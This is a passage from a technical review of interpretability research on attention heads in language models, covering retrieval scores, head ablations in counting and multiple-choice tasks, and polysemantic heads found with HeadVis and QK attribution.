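The fraction scales the contribution from elsewhere down to what L tokens would contribute on average. In another of their invented examples, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. The scaled contribution from elsewhere is 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. The head gets a high LOCOS score because its needle tokens contribute much more on average than the other tokens, even though more than nine tenths of its total contribution comes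 from outside the needle.

Gema and colleagues average this score over every step where the model generates a correct answer token, using only trials where it answers well enough.

The formula also explains why attention works for literal copying. If a head writes whatever token it attends to, u_y · W_O v_j is large only where token j is the answer. Among heads that copy equally strongly, those with more attention on the answer token contribute more, so attention and LOCOS rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ when a head writes something other than what it attends to.

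### Questions that don't match the needle

To test this, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to understand the needle to connect it to the question. The highest copying score of any head was 0.97 on the ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Gema and colleagues describe this as retrieval in which the model produces an answer from the needle's meaning instead of copying it. That seems slightly too strong. The model has to infer which sentence answers the question, but the name "Yuki" must appear somewhere in the context, because nobody could work it out from the Eiffel Tower alone. An earlier head may also have copied "Yuki" to the position of "Eiffel Tower", and a later head could then write the name by attending to that position. In that case, the low copying score would reflect where the model had stored the name, as well as any change of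 meaning inside the head.

The main experiment removed the top-ranked heads and measured ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's answer with that of the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With no heads removed, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on 800 questions that Gema and colleagues hadn't used to select the heads. The table shows its score after they removed 50 heads, about 4% of the total.

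| Heads selected by | ROUGE-L with 50 heads removed |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention on the needle compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Copying score, measured on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Copying score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

When Gema and colleagues removed random heads, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402, however many they removed. Removing only the top 5 heads ranked by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.321, while removing the top 5 ranked by the copying score on literal questions left it at 0.406.

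The second row of the table is the most important comparison. It uses the LOCOS formula with a_j in place of φ_j, so it measures attention in the same places and steps but ignores what the head writes. The paper's abstract compares LOCOS with a "strongest baseline" of 0.292 and omits this control, whose result was 0.148. Most of the copying score's weakness on NoLiMa came from requiring an exact match. Removing that requirement and comparing the needle with the rest of the text closed more than half of the gap between 0.337 and 0, using attention weights alone.

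The head's output still mattered in several models. In Qwen3-32B, removing 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for 50 heads chosen by the attention-only control. LOCOS was also stronger in Gemma-3-12B, but the two methods were about equally good in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

In Gemma-3-27B, the order reversed. Removing 20 heads selected by attention lowered the score to 0.118, while removing 20 selected by LOCOS lowered it only to 0.369. Selecting by attention also lowered the score more when 50 heads were removed. Gema and colleagues tried to explain this by correcting LOCOS for what later layers do to a head's output. The correction closed much of the gap when more heads were removed, but it put worse heads at the top of the ranking. They conclude that where a head attends was more informative in this model than any of their estimates of what it writes.

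Removing the heads LOCOS selected severely damaged retrieval in all six models, while removing those selected by the attention-only control sometimes didn't. LOCOS is therefore more reliable than attention alone, but it isn't always better, and six models from three families are too few to predict which method will work best in a new one.

The type of ablation also matters for the comparison. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the question and was spread roughly evenly. They left the head's output in place. The collapse to 0.000 is evidence that these heads depend on selective attention, even though LOCOS identified them partly by their outputs.

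### Whether the test is circular

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so removing them might lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything. To rule this out, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the right answer but from outside the needle. Removing up to 50 of these heads had no more effect than removing random heads.

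This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the answer's logit. Removing such a head should, if anything, help the right answer. The bottom 50 may include both these heads and heads that raise the answer's logit, and the test would be informative only for the latter. A better control would remove the heads that raise the answer's logit the most in total, regardless of which tokens they attend to.

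Other results are stronger evidence against the objection. With the LOCOS heads removed, the models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular trivia questions and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. If removing the heads simply stopped the models from producing correct answers, they should have done worse on these tasks too. The results also make it less likely that the heads matter only because of the layers they are in, a concern because the random heads were not matched by layer.

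### A preference for late layers

LOCOS measures only direct effects on the logits. If an early head locates the right sentence and a later one writes the answer, LOCOS attributes the whole effect to the later head. The estimate is also more accurate for heads near the end, because fewer layers follow that can change or cancel what they write.

The highest-scoring heads in the Qwen3 models were all in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they were in layers 29 to 34. The top heads in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B were more spread out. Gema and colleagues warn that this pattern is not evidence that retrieval happens only in late layers, because the copying score finds heads across a wider range of layers.

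They also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which can detect effects that pass through later layers. They copied each head's state from a run with the needle into one with the needle removed or scrambled, and scored the head by how far this moved the logits back towards the right answer.

Patching also favoured late layers, so the preference isn't purely an artefact of LOCOS. But the two methods mostly selected different heads, sharing only 2 of their top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS also selected several heads in Gemma-3-12B's first layer that patching didn't. These heads' apparent contribution may never reach the output, or other heads may do the same job, so that patching one at a time has little effect. Gema and colleagues can't tell which. They recommend treating the top LOCOS heads as a group the model needs, without assuming it needs each one.

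### Copied and inferred answers

Gema and colleagues also removed the LOCOS heads selected on NoLiMa and tested the models on ordinary needle-in-a-haystack questions with literal answers. Performance fell in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. The heads that models use for literal and inferred answers therefore overlap considerably.

The overlap probably explains why heads selected for copying can matter for other tasks too. Wu and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase sentences about invented places. It wrote accurate paraphrases with 100 random heads masked, but changed the names and made up details with 100 retrieval heads masked. A paraphrase still has to reproduce names and facts from the original, even though it isn't a literal copy.

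LOCOS had a smaller advantage on two further benchmarks, which Gema and colleagues hadn't used to select heads. MuSiQue asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong asks where an object is after a series of movements. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. But across all six models and both benchmarks, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

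The split between the benchmarks is fairly consistent with a difference between copying and inference. On MuSiQue, removing the heads selected by the copying score hurt performance more than removing the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because the model has to reproduce names from each paragraph. On BABILong, where many sentences mention the same places and the model has to work out which is the latest, removing the copying heads slightly improved accuracy in three models, while removing the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

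Attention is therefore a good way to find the heads a model needs to copy an answer from the text, if the score measures attention to the exact token being copied or the researcher checks the selection by masking. It is less reliable when the model has to infer which passage answers the question. In that case, a researcher who relies on the copying score alone could remove 50 heads from Qwen3-8B, see ROUGE-L fall only from 0.401 to 0.292, and wrongly conclude that retrieval doesn't depend on a small set of heads.

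## Evidence of aggregation in counting and gathering

Aggregation is harder to test for than retrieval because no single token is the right target. A head that combines ten records should attend to all of them, but it could also do that without combining them. Direct evidence would show that changing any one record changes the head's output, and that the model uses that output.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked language models to count records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", hidden in passages from Paul Graham's essays. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 models or pairs of models. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% with three records, 30%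 with ten and 0% with twenty.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens.

### A score for broad attention

A model that answers directly has to produce the number right after "Total:", so Shan and colleagues measured attention from the last token of that prefix. Let m_j be the total attention weight a head puts on the tokens of record j. The fraction of the head's attention on all N records is then M = Σ m_j, and record j's share of it is p_j = m_j / M.

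If H is the entropy of these shares, exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. Dividing it by N gives the coverage, which is 1 if all the records get equal attention. But coverage doesn't depend on how much attention goes elsewhere. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, including four records of 20 tokens each. Its coverage is 1, although only 0.008 of its attention is on records. The broad retrieval score therefore multiplies coverage by M:

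B = M exp(H) / N

With N = 4 and M = 0.8, attention spread evenly over the four records gives H = ln 4 and B = 0.8 × 4 / 4 = 0.8. If all 0.8 is on one record, H = 0 and B = 0.8 × 1 / 4 = 0.2.

For models that write out a list first, Shan and colleagues used a targeted retrieval score, T, which is the head's attention weight on the next record at the token just before the model names that record. T is ordinary target attention mass, except that the target changes as the list grows.

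| Weights on records 1 to 4 | M | exp(H) | Broad score B | Targeted score T, if record 3 is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A broad score of 0.2 can come from strong attention to one record or weak attention to all four, so it helps to report M and coverage separately.

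Shan and colleagues used the broad score to select 32 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole text. On passages with two to ten records, coverage averaged 81.2% for the Qwen heads and 80.3% for the Gemma heads. A head that attended to a single record in each passage would average 21%. The high coverage is partly a result of how the heads were selected, because the broad score includes coverage.

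### Removing the broad heads

Shan and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of the selected broad heads at the answer position, using new passages with one to five records. This moved the model's count by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% when they zeroed the same number of random heads in the same layers. Where Qwen had been right, zeroing the broad heads made it wrong 67.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random heads. The figures for Gemma were 33.3% and 12.5%.

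The broad score therefore identified heads that the models use for counting. The evidence was weaker on two other tasks: naming the record at a given position and counting only one category of record. Removing broad heads lowered accuracy less consistently on these tasks, but the models were right at most 29% of the time before the removal, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Even the clear results don't establish that the heads combine the records. Suppose record k stores the number k, its place in the sequence. A head that attends evenly to N records outputs the average, (N + 1)/2, and a later layer could work out N from that. A head that attends only to the last record outputs N. Removing either head would ruin the count, even though only the first combines the records.

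The layers in which the records matter also don't fit well with the idea that these heads collect the count. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text, then restored the original states at those positions one layer at a time, and they also tried the reverse. At the first layer, this shifted the error in the count by 47% to 50% of the true count. After layer 23 in Qwen, the effect was below 5%, yet the heads with high broad scores are mainly in layers 22 to 29. If the later heads were getting the count from the records, restoring the records just before those layers should have helped more. The information may have moved to other tokens by then.

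The mismatch is larger in Gemma, where the effect was below 5% after layer 18 and the broad heads are mainly in layers 30 to 36. Gemma's later layers reuse keys and values computed by layer 24 or earlier. This would explain why changes after layer 24 have no effect, but not why changes at layers 19 to 22 have so little.

Shan and colleagues also tested the path from records to answer more directly. They restored the records at an early layer, then removed the count-related part of the output of seven heads in Qwen and two in Gemma. Compared with removing an unrelated part of the same size, this raised the error by 12.6% of the true count in Qwen and 9.8% in Gemma. Removing the count-related part of the whole state at the answer position raised it by 53.9% and 52.0%. The heads seem to pass on information that the models use, but these few account for a fairly small part of it.

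### Counts that researchers can read but not change

The models' states at the end of each record do contain information about the record's place in the sequence. Shan and colleagues used linear regression to predict that place from the state, with an R² of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect. Given how often each place occurred in the test, these values correspond to typical errors of about 0.7 and 1.0 records. A classifier that had to name the exact place was right only 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% by chance. Part of the signal may be position in the text, since later records come later in the passage.

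To test whether the models use this signal, Shan and colleagues pushed the last record's state along a direction that tracked the count, at every layer, on ten passages with three records. Gemma's answer never changed. When they pushed Qwen towards a higher count, it changed its answer seven times, but six of the changes were from 3 down to 2. Pushing along random directions also lowered Qwen's answers. A high R² therefore didn't identify a direction that controls the count.

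This failure is only weak evidence against aggregation. If the broad heads average over three records, changing one record moves the average by only a third of that change, so the answer might not change. The direction also came from passages with ten records, and the models may represent three records differently.

### Retrieving the records one at a time

A model that writes out its reasoning can turn counting into a series of retrievals. In one Qwen example with ten records, head 30 of layer 25 gave the next record 92%, 89% and 90% of its attention to records at three successive steps.

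Shan and colleagues removed the heads with the highest targeted scores, 128 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, starting just before the model named the last record. They tested ten passages per model. The table shows the percentage-point increase in failures.

| | Targeted heads removed | Random heads from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, naming the next record | 60 | 10 |
| Qwen, final count | 100 | 36.7 |
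| Gemma, naming the next record | 80 | 6.7 |
| Gemma, final count | 100 | 56.7 |

The results for the next record are good evidence that these heads retrieve it. The final counts are harder to interpret, because removing random heads also ruined more than a third of Qwen's counts and more than half of Gemma's. The heads stayed off while the model wrote everything that followed, so removing them could disrupt the rest of the answer as well as the lookup.

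When only 64 heads were removed, Qwen still named the last record at least nine times out of ten, but it never gave the right total, compared with 86.7% of the time when 64 random heads were removed instead. Qwen had no more records to find after naming the last one, so some of these heads must also help it finish the list or give the total.

### Reading the total from the list

Once the model has written its list, it depends very little on the original records. Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed and zeroed the model's internal states at either the records or the reasoning.

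| Correct final counts | Nothing zeroed | Records zeroed | Written reasoning zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 97% | 97% | 1% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Qwen, unnumbered list | 100% | 91% | 12% |
| Gemma, unnumbered list | 79% | 62% | 30% |

The model often numbers the records in its reasoning, so it could get the total by copying the last number, which is retrieval. With reasoning mode off, the models wrote unnumbered lists, which rule out that shortcut. Zeroing the list still did far more damage than zeroing the records, though the records now contributed somewhat. Attention to the records can therefore show how the model built its list, but it shows little about how the model got the total from that list.

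The model also tracks its place in the list as it writes. In unnumbered lists, Shan and colleagues copied the internal states from a later item into the item before it. The model then skipped to the record that follows the later item in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. When they copied each item's own states back into it, this happened in 0 trials for Qwen and 2 for Gemma.

They describe these states as counters, but the copied states also contain the city and its score. A model that only looks for the record after the last city it named would skip ahead in the same way without counting.

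### Small models trained to count

To see whether both kinds of attention emerge from ordinary training, Shan and colleagues trained two transformers, each with four layers of eight heads. The models had to count how often any of three given characters appeared among 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The model that answered directly reached 21% accuracy, while the one that listed the matching characters first reached 95%. Heads with high broad scores appeared in the first layer of the direct model, and heads with high targeted scores appeared in the last layer of the listing model.

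| Heads removed | Outcome | Selected heads | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 broad heads | Correct final count | 7% | 15% |
| 4 targeted heads | Correct next character | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| 8 targeted heads | Correct next character | 68.2% | 77.3% |

The gaps of 8 to 9 points amount to seven or eight test inputs, and each model had only one training run. The direct model had also barely learned to count, since guessing would give 10%. These results are in the expected direction, but they add little to the evidence from the larger models.

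Two other heads in the small models are more informative. In the model that wrote lists, one head attended from each listed character to the separator just before it. Removing this head at those characters lowered the accuracy of the final count from 95% to 45%, while removing any one of three other heads in its layer left accuracy between 79% and 94%. Neither the broad nor the targeted score would detect this head, because it doesn't attend to the original text.

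In the direct model, removing one first-layer head made the model repeat the marker that introduces the answer, for every input. Shan and colleagues then put the head back but replaced all its values with the value for the letter "o", which wasn't one of the characters to count. This restored the original first prediction every time. The model needed a roughly constant signal from this head, which the head could supply without reading anything from the text.

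### One head gathers and another selects

Heads can also split aggregation between them. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers MMLU's multiple-choice questions. One question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations, with four options: A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port. The model has to reply with a letter.

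In layer 16, head 22 condenses each option at the line break that ends it. At the line break after "B. Access Point", for example, it attends to that option's tokens and writes a mixture of their information. In layer 17, head 24 attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks and puts the most weight on the one after the correct option. Bick and colleagues call head 22 a Gather Head and head 24 an Aggregate Head.

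If aggregation means combining many items, these names are nearly reversed. The Gather Head combines several tokens, while the Aggregate Head mostly picks one of four summaries. If the Aggregate Head puts 0.85 of its attention on the line break after B and 0.05 on each of the other three, its effective number of summaries is 1.8, so its broad score is only 0.45, while its targeted score is 0.85. Bick and colleagues say that such heads often behave like an argmax.

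The line break that the Aggregate Head reads already holds a mixture of tokens, so the two heads together combine information, even though the Aggregate Head on its own looks like a retriever.

To test the two heads, Bick and colleagues removed every layer after the 17th and all the other heads in layers 16 and 17. The remaining model scored 66.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its score fell to 24.4% without the Gather Head and to 25.6% without the Aggregate Head. Scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 39% throughout.

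The effect was much smaller in the complete model, because cutting away the other heads had also removed any backup they provided. Bick and colleagues asked the complete model for the value of one key in a list of 20 key-value pairs. Accuracy was 85.6% with all heads, 76% without the Gather Head and 62% without the Aggregate Head.

They also ranked the 50 heads whose removal most damaged this task, but neither head is on their list for Llama-3.1-8B. A drop to 62% should have put the Aggregate Head near the top. No head on the list is numbered above 23, although the model has 32 heads per layer, so the list may be for a different model.

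The best evidence about attention comes from restricting it. In the cut-down model, Bick and colleagues allowed the Gather Head to attend only within each option and the Aggregate Head only to the tokens that end the options. MMLU accuracy was the same as in the unmodified model. These attention patterns are therefore enough to account for the score, at least on questions in this format.

Bick and colleagues found similar pairs in recurrent models, whose equivalent of attention is more spread out. The Aggregate Heads in these models attend to the right summaries but also to neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained each layer of a recurrent model to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the resulting model scored 33% on MMLU. Swapping in Llama's original Aggregate Head raised the score to 44%, and adding a second one raised it to 50%. The wider spread in the recurrent heads probably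 reflects imprecise retrieval, not aggregation of more information.

Papers also use these terms differently. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) calls a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency, an estimate of influence, flows from one relevant token to the position that predicts the matching word. This is closer to retrieval than to aggregation. Removing these heads made the model's predictions worse than removing control heads did, while removing the heads the paper calls gather heads made no such difference.

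### Selecting heads by their response to a count

Researchers can also change the count and look for the heads whose output changes with it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M, a small language model. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measured how swapping the counts changed the model's preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They shortlisted the heads whose contribution to that preference changed most, then chose among them by ablation and patching. They didn't use attention weights to select the heads.

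Depending on the order of the symbols, removing between 1 and 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the count's effect. Li and colleagues also tested heads selected using the symbols on ordinary sentences, where the model had to judge which of two states had more support among 16 reports. Removing eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

These heads respond to the balance of evidence, but they may not be counting. When Li and colleagues reordered the symbols without changing the counts, the model's preference still shifted, and removing the selected heads also eliminated 60% to 84% of that shift. The single head that was enough when all the Bs came first could be responding to which symbol appears at certain positions.

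High entropy is therefore the weakest evidence of aggregation, since a head that is imprecise or ignores the content can also spread its attention. Broad coverage with a large M shows that the head reads from most of the relevant items, and removing the head tests whether the model relies on it. Qwen's broad heads pass both tests, but they could still be getting the count mainly from one late record. Researchers could check this by replacing the state of one record at a time, just before a broad head reads it, and measuring how the count-related part of the head's output changes. If the head combines the records, most of the replacements should have an effect. If it relies on one late record, only replacing that record should.

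## Heads observed across ordinary text

Researchers usually name a head after its behaviour on one kind of prompt, such as one containing a hidden sentence or a list of records. Such prompts are a tiny part of what a language model reads, and the head may do something else on other text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that collects a head's attention patterns from a large sample of ordinary text. Their paper, *HeadVis*, presents four heads from Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

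### Matching on rhyme

HeadVis's induction score works like Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score but uses ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. It finds early-layer heads that copy literally. Middle-layer heads often match more loosely, which the score misses because it counts only exact repeats.

One of these looser heads works on poems. In one example, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The induction score doesn't count this because "gleam" hasn't appeared before. But the head still follows a kind of induction rule, since it finds an earlier line ending that rhymes and copies whatever came next. Other heads match "aunt" with "uncle", words across languages, or the first items of two lists.

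To find out what such a head matches on, Luger and colleagues used QK attribution, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe in detail. The method needs a sparse dictionary, a separately trained model that breaks the residual stream down into features. Each feature is a direction that researchers label according to the texts where it is active. If f_i and g_k are the strengths of features i and k at the query and key positions, and v_i and v_k are their directions, then

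score = Σ_i Σ_k f_i g_k (v_i · W_QK v_k) + terms for bias and error

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The error terms cover whatever the dictionary fails to represent. Each remaining term is the contribution of one pair of features. The table uses invented numbers for the head that matches rhymes, with each feature's strength in brackets.

| Feature at "gleam" | Line break after an "ee" sound (3) | Any line break (1) |
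|---|---|---|
| "ea" sound at the end of a line (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Text is a poem (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 |

The four terms add up to 5.0. A line break that doesn't follow an "ee" sound would score only −0.1, so the rhyming one would get about 160 times as much attention. In the real head, the pair with the largest contribution was also an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. A similar breakdown of the head's output shows that the head turns a line-break feature into one that promotes a line break, as a literal copying head would, so the looseness is entirely in the QK circuit.

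Kamath and colleagues tested an attribution of this kind by intervening. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attributions suggested that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to remove it in 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that those heads normally compensate.

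QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head gives name A a score of 6 and name B a score of 3. B gets about 5% of the attention if A is present and nearly all of it if A is missing, yet the attribution for B is the same in both cases. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" because they studied one pair of positions at a time.

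### Line breaks, split words and years

The second head came from research on how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains and how wide the earlier lines were. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this mechanism in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. One of the heads involved attends from each line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line between them.

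Luger and colleagues found that the same head also does two unrelated things in ordinary text. When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit. In 1776, for example, the head attends from "776" to "1".

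They checked this using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This is fairly good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because the directions that vary most may have no effect on the attention score. As a stronger test, they suggest building three heads that each perform one function and checking that together they reproduce the original.

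Even a function that looks simple can have unexpected exceptions. When Luger and colleagues put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the attention patterns and attributions had both suggested that it handles every year in the range. A random sample of ten years would miss all 13 exceptions 88% of the time.

A head's other functions can also interfere with the one under study. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead in git diffs, which list changes to code. There, "@@" marks a place where the line count might need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly.

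As a control, they inserted 180 pairs of characters. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that substantially disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to have a larger effect. Here, observing the heads on ordinary text led to a correct prediction about the model's errors, which is stronger evidence than examples that fit a description.

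Earlier research found polysemantic heads in other models. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly promotes the next item in a sequence, but also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looked for 20 relations in the weights of several language models and found that heads often implement more than one. Both suggest that the line-width head isn't an exception.

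### A multiple-choice head with a wider role

Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the correct option was "(B) 1945". A feature for correct answers is active at the right option, and a few heads attend to it from the end of the prompt and copy the option's letter. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature at option B and added it at a wrong option, which shifted the model's answer.

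When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads across ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified sentiment or continued a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it to a position where the model was about to repeat it.

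The head might perform one general function or several separate ones. Principal components didn't help settle this because the head's activations formed a single cloud, so Luger and colleagues examined how the head's weights transform different features. In the residual stream, the feature for correct answers is nearly at right angles to other features for relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head can treat them as versions of the same thing. For the line-width head, the features that ended up close to a year feature were all about years.

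Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. The description "copies relevant content" could apply to almost any retrieval head. A better description would let readers predict which token the head attends to in a new text, so that an example could prove it wrong.

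Different heads can also attend to the same token but write opposite signals. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and wrote a signal that the statement was plausible. When the question said "red", a different set attended from the colour to "banana" and wrote a signal that the statement was wrong. The researchers changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing a feature for yellow with one for red in the queries of both sets. Target attention mass on "banana" would be high in both cases, so a researcher would need to know which heads were attending to tell the cases apart.

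### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends between places, people and teams, but Luger and colleagues couldn't tell from the attention patterns how it chose among them. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in a list that was outside Europe.

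They therefore generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in a named country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Choosing a city at random would give 20%. A top-1 retrieval test that counted the country's own cities as correct targets would therefore score this head close to zero, even though its attention depends on which cities belong to the country.

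Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to explain how this happens. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices, it was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. So the head mainly lowers the scores of a country's own cities, and the foreign city gets more attention because it avoids this reduction. Luger and colleagues call the mechanism same-set suppression. It acts on attention, whereas copy suppression in GPT-2 acts on logits.

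The result is strong for sentences of this form, but it measures only which city gets more attention, not how much of the head's attention goes to cities. Same-set suppression also doesn't account for much of what the head does in ordinary text, where some of the examples aren't about places and others involve only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of the head's behaviour with places.

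### Attention from "Ivory" to "a"

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". At first this looks like a mistake or an attention sink, because the word "a" holds no information about any country.

QK attribution gave a different explanation. The pair of features that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Ivory Coast was the only other country in the text, so the head was again attending between something that fits and something that doesn't, but this time the query was at the place that didn't fit.

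To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with other places and measured the attention to "a":

| Place at the query | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Median of 51 other African countries | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka support the explanation, but most of the drop in weight from 0.87 to 0.08 would have happened with a typical replacement. The odds of attending to "a" rather than anything else are 6.7 to 1 with Ivory Coast, 0.37 to 1 with the median country, and 0.09 to 1 with Zambia. Same-set suppression explains the further drop by a factor of about four between the median country and Zambia, but not why the weight is so much higher with Ivory Coast than with most other countries.

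The remaining question is how a Zambian feature got to "a". The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to. The steps are therefore:

1. The earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambian features at "a".
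2. The later head's key at "a" now contains information about Zambia.
3. The query at "Ivory" contains information about Ivory Coast.
4. The two produce a high score, and the later head attends to "a".

This is an example of composition between heads. The last link would be more certain if Luger and colleagues had also found that the attention to "a" disappeared when they removed the earlier head or replaced "chikumbuso" with an unrelated name.

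This example shows how a measure that depends on marked tokens can mislead. A researcher who marked "chikumbuso" as the target would find a target mass of at most 0.13 and might conclude that the later head ignores the information about Zambia. Someone who looked only at the word with the largest weight would conclude that the head attends to an article. Both would be wrong because a position in the residual stream can hold much more than its own token. For example, Bick and colleagues' Gather Head stores the content of an answer option at a line break.

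### Finding the signals that cause attention

QK attribution can explain only what the dictionary represents. For the question about the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully work out how the feature for correct answers arose, because error terms hid some of its inputs.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use the model's own weights instead of a dictionary. Their visual summary, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, poses the problem as a counterfactual. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written along those directions.

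The method finds the directions by applying singular value decomposition to W_QK. This splits the matrix into separate channels, each pairing one direction at the query with one direction at the key. Usually, a few channels account for most of the score. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the method can then use a single run of the model to calculate how much each earlier component contributed through those channels.

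The softmax complicates the calculation because it isn't linear. Franco and Crovella replaced it with relative attention, which is the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. With scores of 1, 0, 3 and 0, the third token's relative attention is 3 − 1/3 = 2.67, and its attention weight is 0.81. If another component lowers the last score from 0 to −10, relative attention more than doubles, to 6, but the weight rises only to 0.84. The method would treat that component as an important cause although it hardly changed the attention weight.

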